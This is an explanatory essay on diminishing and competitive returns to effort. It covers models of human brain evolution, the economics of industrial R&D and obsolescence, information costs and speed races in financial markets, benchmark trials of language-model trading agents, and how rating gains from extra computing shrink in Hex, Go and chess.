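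González-Forero and Gardner varied how often females faced each of four kinds of problem and looked for the mix that gave the best match to a modern woman's brain and body.

| Problem | Share in the best match | Effect of a larger share on brain size |
|---|---|---|
| Getting food alone | 60% | Larger |
| Getting food with a partner | 30% | Smaller |
| Competing against another individual | 0% | Larger or smaller, depending on how learning pays off |
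| Competing with a partner against another pair | 10% | Usually smaller |

This mix produced a brain of about 1.3 kg. Cooperation made brains smaller because each partner could rely on the other's skills instead of learning them. With no social problems, brains would have grown even larger than ours, according to an article about the model in The Conversation.

Competition between individuals was a poor explanation for human brains. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains that when one individual becomes more skilled, its rivals can too, and the gain shrinks. A nut, by contrast, doesn't get harder to crack as animals get better at cracking it. In some versions of the model, competition produced larger brains but left females with too little energy to grow human-sized bodies. When competition was more frequent, skill could stop giving any net benefit, and females did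 best by growing very little and reproducing early. Some combinations of cooperation and competition between groups started an arms race, but brain sizes then rose and fell in cycles or collapsed.

This is evidence that an arms race alone could not produce the human brain, but it applies only to competition for energy. The model doesn't include competition for mates, which seemed to help maintain learning ability in Hollis and Kawecki's fruit flies.

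Many animals struggle to get food but have not evolved brains like ours. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains evolved only when females kept benefiting from learning as they became more skilled. They suggest that culture could make this possible, because a skilled individual can go on learning from what others already know, but they did not model culture directly. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) made culture central to a rival model of brain growth in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*.

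The researchers chose the percentages in the table because they gave the right adult brain and body sizes, not because they had measured how our ancestors lived, so the match in size is not an independent test. Better evidence comes from results they fitted less directly, such as the timing of childhood and adolescence, which the model got mostly right. It did worse on the course of evolution. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) report that the simulated brains of *Homo habilis*, an early human species, swung between 400 g and almost 1,000 g before settling at the right size.

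*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) revised the explanation by following evolution step by step, whereas the earlier version calculated only where it would end up. In the new model, natural selection acted directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determined how many offspring a female had, and not on brain size or skill. Larger brains evolved because the genetic changes that produced them also tended to give females more follicles later in life. Difficult food problems and continued learning mattered because they created this link.

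That result follows partly from the model's assumptions. All females of the same age are equally likely to survive, and fertility depends directly on follicles alone, so selection could act only through follicles. If a larger brain also helped its owner escape predators, as it may have done for female guppies, selection would have favoured it directly.

In the revised model, the value of a larger brain also fell as brains grew. When brains were the size of those of *Homo habilis*, a larger one was usually an advantage once all its indirect effects on reproduction were counted. At modern human size, the marginal return was slightly negative, so a slightly smaller brain would have been better. Brains stayed at modern human size because genes in the model control how the body divides its energy between tissues at each age, and almost no change in that division would have left a female with more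 offspring.

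## Industrial research and what each extra scientist adds

US companies spend about three times as much on research and development (R&D) as they did in the late 1970s, after inflation, but their sales per worker grow no faster. Economists disagree about whether each extra scientist now discovers less or whether discoveries now contribute less to the economy.

### The research equation

Much of the argument starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

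new knowledge per year = δ × H^λ × A^φ

Here H is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing knowledge and δ is a constant. In an earlier model by Paul Romer, λ and φ were both 1, so more researchers meant permanently faster growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) explain in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that this prediction failed because the number of researchers rose substantially while growth stayed fairly constant. Jones changed the equation to account for this.

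The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the new knowledge they produce. But some researchers will pursue the same idea, which economists call stepping on toes, so λ is below 1. At 0.75, doubling the researchers produces only 68% more new knowledge.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Past discoveries can serve as tools for new ones, which raises φ, but researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, which lowers it. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers keeps knowledge growing by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, that percentage falls as knowledge accumulates, which is what Jones and his followers mean by ideas getting harder to find. If φ is 0.5, for example, the same researchers discover 41% more each year once knowledge has doubled, but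 the growth rate of knowledge is 29% lower.

With φ below 1, steady growth needs a growing number of researchers:

growth rate of knowledge = λ × growth rate of researchers / (1 − φ)

With λ at 0.75 and φ at 0.5, a research workforce that grows by 2% a year keeps knowledge growing by 3% a year. If the workforce stops growing, researchers still make discoveries, but the growth rate of knowledge falls towards zero.

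### Eighteen times the researchers for the same progress

Research productivity is the proportional improvement in a technology divided by the research effort behind it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017, final version 2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured it for computer chips, crops, medicine and the economy as a whole. They counted effort in "effective researchers", meaning total research spending divided by a scientist's wage. An industry that spends $80 million a year on research when scientists earn $80,000 has 1,000 effective researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment.

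Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014, but in 2014 they needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year. According to the magazine Asterisk, the yields of major US crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research aimed at raising them grew between sixfold and 24-fold. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 20-fold since the 1930s, and productivity growth has slowed.

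These cases differ more than the annual rates suggest. Chip density grew about three-million-fold while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. Crop yields rose by about 80%, while research on them grew at least sixfold. Ideas for better chips got harder to find, but slowly compared with how much the chips improved.

In a review for the OECD, also called *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy finds that researchers largely agree on the data but disagree about how to measure research productivity. US corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year from 1980 to 2008, while US agricultural research stayed roughly constant. That was a 1.5% improvement at the start, when an acre produced about 100 bushels, but about 1% by the end. Bloom and colleagues would call this falling research productivity. Their critics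 reply that the same effort produced the same number of extra bushels each year.

Another objection is that progress comes mostly from inventing new kinds of technology. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues make this case against Bloom's paper, and Clancy illustrates it with the car, which made breeding faster horses unnecessary. *Resetting the innovation clock* (2025) models economic growth in a similar way. In the model, companies improve their existing products until they run out of improvements and leave the market. New companies then bring in new products, which can be improved in turn, so growth continues.

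Bloom and colleagues tried to allow for this by using measures that new technologies would also improve. Medicine has moved from antibiotics to chemotherapy to gene therapy, but each year of life saved took more clinical trials and more scientific articles than before. Companies also needed more and more research to increase their sales or market value by a given percentage. Sales depend on many things besides research, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from chips.

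Even a steep fall in research productivity doesn't mean that companies should do less research, because the stopping rule depends on how much money a researcher earns the company. A 1% improvement is worth ten times as much in an industry ten times the size, so a researcher who achieves a smaller percentage gain than a predecessor may still earn the company more.

### More patents, but not more growth

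Bloom and colleagues inferred the supply of ideas from growth. Fort and colleagues separately measured how many ideas companies got from their research and how much those ideas contributed to growth. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private employers from 1977 to 2021.

Patents per dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their original level. In the late 1970s, a company that raised its R&D by 10% could expect about 2.5% more patents, compared with 4.6% more in the 2010s. The extra patents don't seem to be trivial, because citations by other companies also rose relative to spending. Breakthrough patents, whose wording is unlike that of earlier patents but similar to that of later ones, rose sharply during the computer and internet boom and then fell back, but ended above their starting level. Among publicly traded companies, though, patents per dollar fell, which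 may explain why some earlier researchers saw a decline.

This contradicts Bloom's result less directly than it seems, because patents per dollar is an absolute measure, like extra bushels per acre. If φ is between 0 and 1, researchers produce more patents each year as knowledge grows but add a smaller percentage to the total. Fort and colleagues acknowledge this difference and report that the percentage growth rate of the national patent stock has also risen. But R&D spending nearly tripled over the period, so research productivity in Bloom's sense held steady only if that rate nearly tripled too.

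Their results on growth are more of a problem for the view that ideas are running out. In the late 1970s, if a company's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew about 1.2 points faster. By the 2010s the difference was 3.7 points. The growth in sales per worker that wasn't explained by patents or by company size and age rose until the early 1990s, then fell steadily and ended close to where it began.

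Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because the largest ones keep competitors out. Asterisk describes related evidence that less productive companies have been gaining market share from more productive ones, so good ideas spread through less of the economy. Both explanations are plausible, but unexplained growth is whatever the calculation leaves over, so it also includes the effects of recessions, regulation and any valuable ideas that companies kept secret instead of patenting.

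### Research that makes a rival's research obsolete

Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, ask why companies would keep spending more if their research were becoming so much less productive. They used Census Bureau data on US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, with more than 670,000 yearly records of individual plants. In the early years, doubling a company's R&D was associated with about 0.7% more output from the same labour, machinery and materials. In the last decade of the data, it was associated with about 1.3% more. The effect was roughly twice as large for the market leader in an industry as for other companies, and too small to detect for companies less than five years old.

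They also estimated the gross return, the extra revenue a company earns each year per dollar of accumulated research. It rose too, and so did their estimate of obsolescence, the share of that research's value lost each year because rivals bring out something better.

| Period | Gross return on research | Estimated yearly obsolescence |
|---|---|---|
| 1977–1991 | 8.8% | 12.3% |
| 1992–1999 | 5.8% | 8.0% |
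| 2000–2007 | 21.6% | 23.9% |
| 2008–2018 | 23.5% | 31.5% |

A company should invest in research until the gross return just covers the interest on the money and the loss from obsolescence. If interest is 5% and research loses 15% of its value each year, the last dollar invested has to bring in 20 cents a year. A higher gross return suggests that one of these costs has gone up. Interest rates fell over the period, scientists' wages fell slightly relative to other wages, and tax treatment became more generous. Ando and colleagues therefore concluded that research must have become obsolete faster.

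They then looked for direct signs of it. A company tended to spend less on research the year after its rivals spent more, and this effect grew much stronger over time. The obsolescence rates in the table come from the size of this effect. VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet for personal computers, illustrates the kind of loss they mean. It came out in 1979 and soon had more than 18 rivals. One of them, Lotus, took over the market a few years later.

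In *Obsolete Firms*, Ma measured obsolescence differently, using patents and citations. Companies whose technology was becoming obsolete later had much lower growth and productivity, especially in competitive markets.

Ando and colleagues' own figures make it doubtful that the net return, after obsolescence, stayed about the same, as they suggest it may have. The gross returns in the table assume 15% obsolescence throughout. With 10% in the first period and 30% in the last, rates closer to their own estimates, gross returns would be 6.4% and 48.3%, and net returns would rise from about −4% to 18%. Companies are unlikely to have lost money on research for fifteen years, so the upward trend is probably more reliable than the exact levels. The study also covers only manufacturing, and Fort and colleagues found that manufacturers' share of US patents fell from over 70% in the 1970s to 30% in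 the 2010s.

### How research can pay each company but not the economy

Suppose customers spend $110 million a year on a product that costs $100 million a year to make. The best version is 10% better than the next best, so its maker can charge 10% more than it costs. A rival then develops a version that is another 10% better. The rival charges the same price, takes all the sales and earns the $10 million a year that the old leader earned before. The research has paid off for the rival, but the two companies together earn no more than they did.

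Customers gain because they get a better product at the same price. If companies replaced each other's products more often and the improvements were just as large, the economy should grow faster. Ando and colleagues argue that rising obsolescence can still slow growth, because knowledge loses its value before much of it can accumulate. A company that spends $100 million a year builds up research worth about $810 million if 12.3% becomes obsolete each year, but only about $320 million if 31.5% does. At the higher rate, more of the spending goes to replacing existing products instead of developing new ones.

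Companies can also waste effort by racing for the same discovery. Glenn Loury analysed such races in *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979). In his model, a company that spends more on research is more likely to make the discovery in any given year, and the first company to make it takes the whole reward.

Suppose a discovery is worth $30 million a year, and a patent lets the winner collect all of that for five years, or $150 million. One lab would take five years on average to make the discovery, two would take two and a half years, and three would take one year and eight months. A third lab therefore has a one in three chance of winning, worth $50 million, but it brings the discovery forward by only ten months, which is worth $25 million to society. The lab gains more than society does because it reduces the other labs' chances of winning. If a lab costs $40 million, the third one will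 enter even though society would be better off without it.

Loury showed that when companies can freely join such a race, too many do. Each added rival leads the others to spend less, but the discovery still comes sooner. The private return is higher than the social return, as in the contest over a $100 prize, although that contest produces nothing and the race produces a discovery.

The race leaves out the benefits to companies that learn from a discovery they didn't make. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) tried to measure both effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*. They could separate the two because companies that work on similar technology don't always sell similar products, and companies that sell similar products don't always work on similar technology. Research by companies with similar technology helped a company, while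 research by companies with similar products hurt it. The benefit was larger than the harm, so the social return on research was about 55%, compared with a private return of 21%.

That evidence suggests companies do too little research. But the data end in 2001, and most of the rise in obsolescence that Ando and colleagues found came after the 1990s. If rivals now cancel more of each other's gains, that shortfall may have shrunk.

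More competition doesn't always lead to more research either. In *Competition and Innovation*, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2005) compared British industries and found an inverted-U relation, in which companies produced the largest number of valuable patents when competition was moderate and fewer when it was very weak or very strong.

Their explanation depends on whether rivals are level. Suppose a clear leader earns $50 million a year and a company that has fallen behind earns nothing. If competition is weak, two level companies might earn $40 million each, so pulling ahead is worth only $10 million. If it is fierce, they might earn $5 million each, so pulling ahead is worth $45 million. But fierce competition also discourages a company that is behind, since catching up is worth $5 million instead of $40 million. As competition increases, level companies try harder to pull ahead, more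 industries end up with a clear leader, and eventually the effort lost from companies that are behind outweighs the extra effort from level ones.

### When AI makes research thinking cheaper

Suppose AI doubled the effective number of researchers once, and the research workforce then kept growing at its old rate. With λ at 0.75 and φ at 0.5, new knowledge would at first arrive 68% faster. The growth rate would gradually return to its old level, leaving the stock of knowledge about 2.8 times as large as it would otherwise be. Faster growth would last only if effective research effort kept growing faster, as it might if AI systems did the research that improves AI.

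This calculation treats research as a single activity, but AI speeds up some parts of it much more than others. If a project needs six months of thinking and four months of experiments, instant thinking would still leave the four months of experiments, so a laboratory could complete at most two and a half times as many projects. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

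Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science* and found signs of such a bottleneck. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Respondents also spent substantial time checking AI output. These figures are the scientists' own estimates and don't show how many more discoveries the saved time led to.

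A growing backlog of hypotheses can still be useful. A laboratory that can run 20 experiments a month benefits from a 21st hypothesis if that hypothesis is better than one of the 20 it would otherwise have tested. Extra AI reasoning can help choose which experiments to run, but only if the AI can tell good hypotheses from bad ones before testing.

Software companies have a similar bottleneck, although they need no physical experiments. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* Downloads didn't rise to match. Release counts don't measure improvements in what each release contains, so users may have gained more than 30%, but the download figures suggest they gained far less than 180%.

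Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found one reason in records from 718 companies. After companies adopted AI agents that write code, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more of the code needed changes. The agents reduced the effort of writing code but not of deciding whether to accept it. If companies find a way to review code with less effort, more of the gain from writing it with agents will reach users.

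Competition can also use up the savings. In the race for the $150 million patent, three labs take part when each costs $40 million, and together they spend $120 million. If AI halves the cost of a lab, seven take part and the total rises to $140 million. The discovery then comes about 11 months sooner, which is worth about $29 million to society and leaves it about $9 million better off after the extra spending. If the number of labs had stayed at three, society would have saved $60 million.

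## Traders who pay to know first

Traders pay for research too, but they can profit from it only by trading, and their trades give other people clues about what they know. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) showed that this limits both how much traders can earn from research and how accurate prices can be.

### Why prices can't reveal everything

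Suppose a company's shares are equally likely to be worth $90 or $110, and a trader can find out which by spending $500 on research. If nobody has done the research, the shares sell for about $100. A trader who learns that they are worth $110 can buy 1,000 of them and make $10,000.

Other traders can do the same research, and their buying pushes the price up. If it reaches $110, anyone can infer the result from the price. The traders who paid $500 then know no more than those who paid nothing, so each would do better to save the money and watch the price. But if they all do that, the price goes back to $100 and the research is worth $10,000 again, so the market can't settle at either price.

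Grossman and Stiglitz solve this problem by assuming that the number of shares for sale varies unpredictably, so prices also move for reasons unrelated to research. When the price rises, traders who haven't done the research can't tell whether others have found good news or fewer shares are for sale. The price therefore reveals only part of what the researchers know, and they can profit from the rest.

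That profit shrinks as more traders do the research, because the price gives away more and there are fewer uninformed traders to profit from. Grossman and Stiglitz's equations imply that the most a trader would pay for the research is:

(1 / 2a) × ln(uncertainty after seeing only the price / uncertainty after doing the research)

Here a measures how much traders dislike risk, and uncertainty means the variance of what the shares might be worth. The table shows a made-up example in which the research removes three quarters of the uncertainty and 1 / 2a is $1,000.

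| Share of traders who do the research | Uncertainty after seeing only the price ÷ uncertainty after research | Most a trader would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | $1,386 |
| 20% | 2.50 | $916 |
| 40% | 1.60 | $470 |
| 60% | 1.30 | $262 |
| 80% | 1.18 | $163 |
| 100% | 1.12 | $109 |

If the research costs $470, 40% of traders will do it. If fewer did, the research would be worth more than it costs and others would join in, and if more did, some would stop. The 40% earn just enough extra to cover their costs, so they end up no better off than the 60% who only watch the price.

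If the cost of research halves to $235, the share of traders doing it rises to 64%, so total spending on it falls by only a fifth. The researchers are still no better off than everyone else, but the price now reflects about 91% of what they know instead of 80%. Grossman and Stiglitz left open whether more accurate prices are worth what traders spend to produce them.

Beyond a certain accuracy, better research reduces the share of traders who do it, and that share approaches zero as the research becomes perfect. This happens because traders with more accurate information trade more heavily on it, which reveals more of it to other traders.

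### Who gains from a fund manager's skill

Many people leave the research to a fund manager. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) showed that managers could be skilled even if their clients do no better on average than people who hold the whole market, and even if last year's best funds are no more likely than others to do well this year.

Their explanation is that investors move money to successful funds, and large funds are harder to run well because putting more money into a good idea pushes up the price the fund pays. Suppose a manager could beat the market by 6 percentage points a year with a tiny fund, but loses 1 point for every $100 million in the fund, and charges a 1% fee. With $100 million, clients beat the market by 4 points after the fee. That attracts more money until the fund reaches $500 million, when clients earn exactly the market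 return.

The manager now collects $5 million a year. A less skilled manager, who could beat the market by only 3 points with a tiny fund, would attract $200 million and collect $2 million. The better manager's extra skill earns him or her $3 million more a year, but clients get the same return from both funds.

In an earlier version of the paper, Berk and Green matched the model to data on how money moves between funds and how long funds survive. The data were consistent with about 80% of managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. This figure is inferred from the model rather than measured directly. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles changes in a fund's size from its own gains and losses.

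### The race to trade first

Some traders pay to act on public news slightly before anyone else. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame this on the fact that most exchanges process orders continuously, one at a time.

Suppose a trading firm is offering shares at $100.00 when public news makes them worth $100.05. The firm tries to cancel its offer while ten others try to buy. If all eleven are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in eleven. Otherwise one of the ten makes 5 cents a share from news that everyone received at the same moment. The firm has to make up for these losses by offering all its customers slightly worse prices.

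Being slightly faster than the others is therefore very valuable. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes a private $300 million cable, built in 2010, that carried trading data between Chicago and New York a few thousandths of a second faster. If every firm buys the same extra speed, each wins as often as before, as in the contest between two equal players. A firm that wins a speed race only makes the price change an instant sooner, while traders who research a company add new information to its price.

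These races are hard to study because ordinary trading records leave out failed orders. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares this to seeing only the winner of a race. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) avoided this problem by using the messages traders sent to the London Stock Exchange, including those that arrived too late.

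Aquilina and colleagues found about one race per minute for each company in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they accounted for about 20% of trading in those shares. Six firms had over 80% of the wins and losses, so the fastest traders were mostly racing each other.

The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). For other investors, the races worked like a tax of about 0.5 basis points, or $50 on a $1 million trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. This estimate covers what firms can win but not what they spend trying to win it, and its accuracy depends on how well London represents other exchanges.

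Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions to remove the reward for speed. An exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second, then match them all at a single price. A firm 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals would benefit only from news that arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, or about one news item in 10,000.

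The rest of the time, the firm offering shares at $100.00 could cancel before the auction. If it didn't, the ten buyers would bid against each other, pushing the price towards $100.05 and giving most of the 5 cents to the seller. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. Research would still be profitable, because traders who hadn't done it wouldn't know to bid the price up.

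### AI models as traders

AI models can now do much of the reading and analysis that traders used to pay people for. But anyone can rent the same models, so Grossman and Stiglitz's argument suggests that using one to study public information won't earn much. Most of the recent trials support this.

In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six small and mid-sized language models trade shares in 56 large US companies. The trials replayed the crash and rebound of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026, and included trading costs. In 2026 no model averaged a return above 8.1%, while an S&P 500 index fund returned 12.1% and a simple rule that followed price trends returned 19.0%.

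Wang then looked for alpha, the part of a return not explained by the market as a whole or by broad types of share, such as those of fast-growing companies. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The models' trades did about as well as trades in random companies from the same industries.

All five models that traded regularly preferred companies with good news, but the price had usually moved before they could trade. Wang shows how easy it is to overlook this when testing a strategy. A simple rule that bought after good company results and bet against companies with bad ones earned 0.32% per trade in a test where it traded at the afternoon's closing price using news from that evening. With the timing corrected, it lost 0.07% per trade.

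Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested ten models from leading AI companies on Chinese shares over 548 trading days. They hid company names and dates so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Five of the ten beat the market's return of 37%, led by Qwen3.6-Plus with 85% and GPT-5.5 with 61%. But the models had mostly bought types of share that happened to do well. After removing that effect, Zhu and colleagues found that nine of the ten had lost money through their choice of companies, and the tenth, Claude Opus 4.7, had gained 0.2%. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to sixth. The four models with the lowest returns traded the most.

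Models that do better at other tasks don't reliably earn more. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) compared models' trading returns with their scores on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. The correlation was 0.05 for shares and −0.38 on Polymarket, where people bet on future events. Models built for long reasoning did no better than the others.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that runs AI trading agents, compared three leading models on the same 416 trading situations, recorded over seven days. It found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions, but the full set cost $203.61 to run with Claude Fable 5 and $8.25 with Qwen3.7-Plus. If their decisions are equally good, the more expensive model earns less after costs. A fixed rule that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain improved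 results by 0.39% per position, which was not enough to make the agents profitable.

Barton and colleagues also report on 3,505 accounts, all run by the same model, that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. At one point 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour. Only 16% of the accounts finished with a profit. Traders who reach the same conclusion at once drive up the price they pay, but the platform's 2.3% fee on each trade would also have made it hard for anyone to profit.

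*AlphaForgeBench* (2026), which had models design trading strategies instead of making each trade, found larger differences between them. The best model's strategies returned 5.5 percentage points a year more than the worst model's. Designing a strategy may make better use of a model's abilities. But the strategies covered five years, and the models could have learned about much of that period in training.

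We can learn little from these trials about an AI model with information of its own, such as private data on a company's sales. They also didn't include the strongest models now available. Poor returns don't show that the models' analysis is worthless, because if professional traders use similar models, prices will already reflect much of what the models can find.

Most of the trials were also too short to separate skill from luck. In Wang's trials, two runs of the same model over the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. After a year of trading, the standard error on a run's alpha was about 7.2 points. With that much error, it would take about eight years to show convincingly that a model beat the market by 5 points a year, and about fifty years if it beat the market by 2 points a year.

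If luck mattered about as much in Zhu and colleagues' trial, it could have raised or lowered a model's result by some 20 points over the whole period. The four weakest models lost between 38 and 78 points through their choice of companies, which is probably too much for luck to explain. The other six were within 16 points of each other, so even that trial was too short to show which of them was best.

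## What extra computing wins in chess, Hex and Go

A chess program can play thousands of games in a few days, so researchers can measure its skill quickly, while measuring a share trader's skill can take decades. The rules never change and both players see the whole board, so a program that wins more often must be choosing better moves. Researchers can give one program more computing, count its wins, and see how its score changes more clearly than they could with animals, companies or markets.

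### The Elo rating

Chess players measure strength with a rating that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Only the gap between two ratings matters. If a player's rating is D points higher than the opponent's, then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the score each can expect, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 50%. The stronger player expects 64% with a lead of 100 points, 76% with 200, 91% with 400 and 99% with 800. The Elo scale has no upper limit, but a game can limit how high a player's rating goes, because no amount of computing improves on perfect play.

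The formula assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often. This assumption fails completely in rock-paper-scissors but works well enough in most board games.

### Doubling the computing in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks learned by AlphaZero, a method in which a program plays itself and searches possible continuations to improve on its first choice of move. Jones saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, played them against each other, and recorded the best rating reached with each amount of computing.

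The rating curve had the same shape on every board. With very little training, programs played no better than at random. Then their rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in computing, until it levelled off at perfect play. Hex can't end in a draw, and whoever moves first can always win by playing perfectly. Two perfect programs therefore each win the games they start, and more computing wouldn't help either one win more often.

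Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by seven. On the 9×9 board, reaching perfect play took just under three hours of training on one gaming graphics card. If the pattern continued, an 11×11 board would need about 49 times as much computing.

On the rising part of the curve, a program with twice its opponent's computing wins about two thirds of the games. Jones compares this to a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing, and the highest number wins. If one player draws two numbers and the other draws one, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. Hex programs might work similarly, with more computing giving them more strategies to choose from, but Jones says the match may be a coincidence. The measured slope of 500 points per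 tenfold increase in computing is 150 points per doubling, which gives an expected score of 70%, slightly more than two thirds.

The toy model is the same as the contest over a $100 prize, in which a player's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. On the Elo scale, that contest has a slope of 400 points per tenfold increase. For other slopes, two equal players who buy computing for a single match would each spend:

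prize × (rating points per tenfold increase / 1,600)

At 400 points, this gives the familiar spending of $25 each. At Hex's 500 points, each player would spend about $31 and expect to keep $19. Players spend more of the prize competing for it when the curve is steeper.

A program can also use more computing during the game, by searching further ahead before each move. Jones found that ten times as much training let a program reach the same rating with about a fifteenth as much computing during games. Whether that saves money depends on how much the program will play. If training costs $1,000 and the games would cost $5,000, training the program ten times as much raises the total from $6,000 to about $10,300. If the games would cost $100,000, the total falls from $101,000 to about $16,700. The extra training breaks even when the games would otherwise cost about $9,600.

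Jones's results date from 2021 and cover only small boards. To check whether they depended on Elo's assumption about A, B and C, Jones also tested every version against a single top program. The ratings were noisier and the slope was 600 instead of 500, but the curves looked similar. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros found the same kind of steady improvement in Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game.

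The evidence for Go is less detailed. In 2017 DeepMind rated its program AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 when it searched ahead and 3,055 when it played its network's first choice. Search clearly helped a great deal, but we can't tell from two ratings how much each doubling of computing added or where the gains began to shrink.

### Doubling the search in chess

Chess programs far below the top still gain a lot from more search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested a small network against a fixed opponent. The network scored 54% when it examined 400 continuations per move, 66% with 1,000 and 75% with 1,600. Each doubling added about 81 rating points. Examining 10,000 continuations instead of 600 changed the program's move in 28% of positions.

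Stronger engines gain less from extra time. In Rebel's *time odds matches*, a set of tests from October 2021, each of 11 engines played against a copy of itself that had twice as much time. The table shows four of the engines.

| Engine | Approximate rating | Gain from 1 to 2 seconds a move | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds | Draws at 8 against 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
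| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3,200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 69% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |

The results of individual steps are noisy, but the gains clearly shrink and draws become more common as engines get stronger and have more time. *Pre-release study about draw rates and diminishing returns* describes a match from the same year in which Stockfish 14 had 12 times as much time as its copy, and all 12 games were draws. Both sides had at least five minutes a game and a much faster computer than in Rebel's tests, so even the copy with less time was playing very well.

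Stockfish 14 gains 24 rating points with each doubling of computing, or 80 with a tenfold increase. If two players each ran a copy in a game for $100, with the prize split in a draw, each would spend only $5 on computing. Rivals have less reason to spend money on extra computing when it rarely changes the result.

### How draws hide an advantage

Nearly all games between top engines now end in draws if they start from a balanced position. *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2* (Uski, November 2025) reports two 100-game matches between Stockfish 17.1 and a newer build. 98% of the games were draws when each side had a minute plus a little extra per move, and all of them were draws when each side had twice as long. A model fitted to far more of Stockfish's games, in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), gives a 98.7% chance of a draw from a position that the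 engine evaluates as level.

This doesn't prove that the engines play perfectly. Two versions of the same program may miss the same winning chances, and nobody has proved that perfect chess ends in a draw, though most experts believe it does.

Draws also shrink rating gaps. Engine testers get around this by starting games from positions that favour one side, then having the engines swap colours and play the position again. The Stockfish project's *Useful data* shows how much the choice of position matters when Stockfish 17 plays Stockfish 14.

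| Time for Stockfish 14 (Stockfish 17 always has one minute plus 0.6 seconds a move) | Stockfish 17's lead from balanced positions | Lead from unbalanced positions |
|---|---|---|
| Same time | 72 | 164 |
| 4 times as long | 19 | 88 |
| 8 times as long | 7 | 46 |

Over three doublings of time, Stockfish 14 gained about 21 points per doubling from balanced positions and 39 from unbalanced ones. Much of the apparent fall in the value of search therefore comes from games that neither side can easily win. Stockfish 17 had a lead of only 72 points, but it won about 13,500 pairs of games from balanced positions and lost 131, with the other 22,000 or so tied.

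The Stockfish project estimates that the older engine needs 16 times as long to match the newer one in these games, but only six times as long when games are six times faster. Better software replaces more computing in slow games because each doubling of computing adds less there. Software is still improving. Stockfish 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18, and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost.

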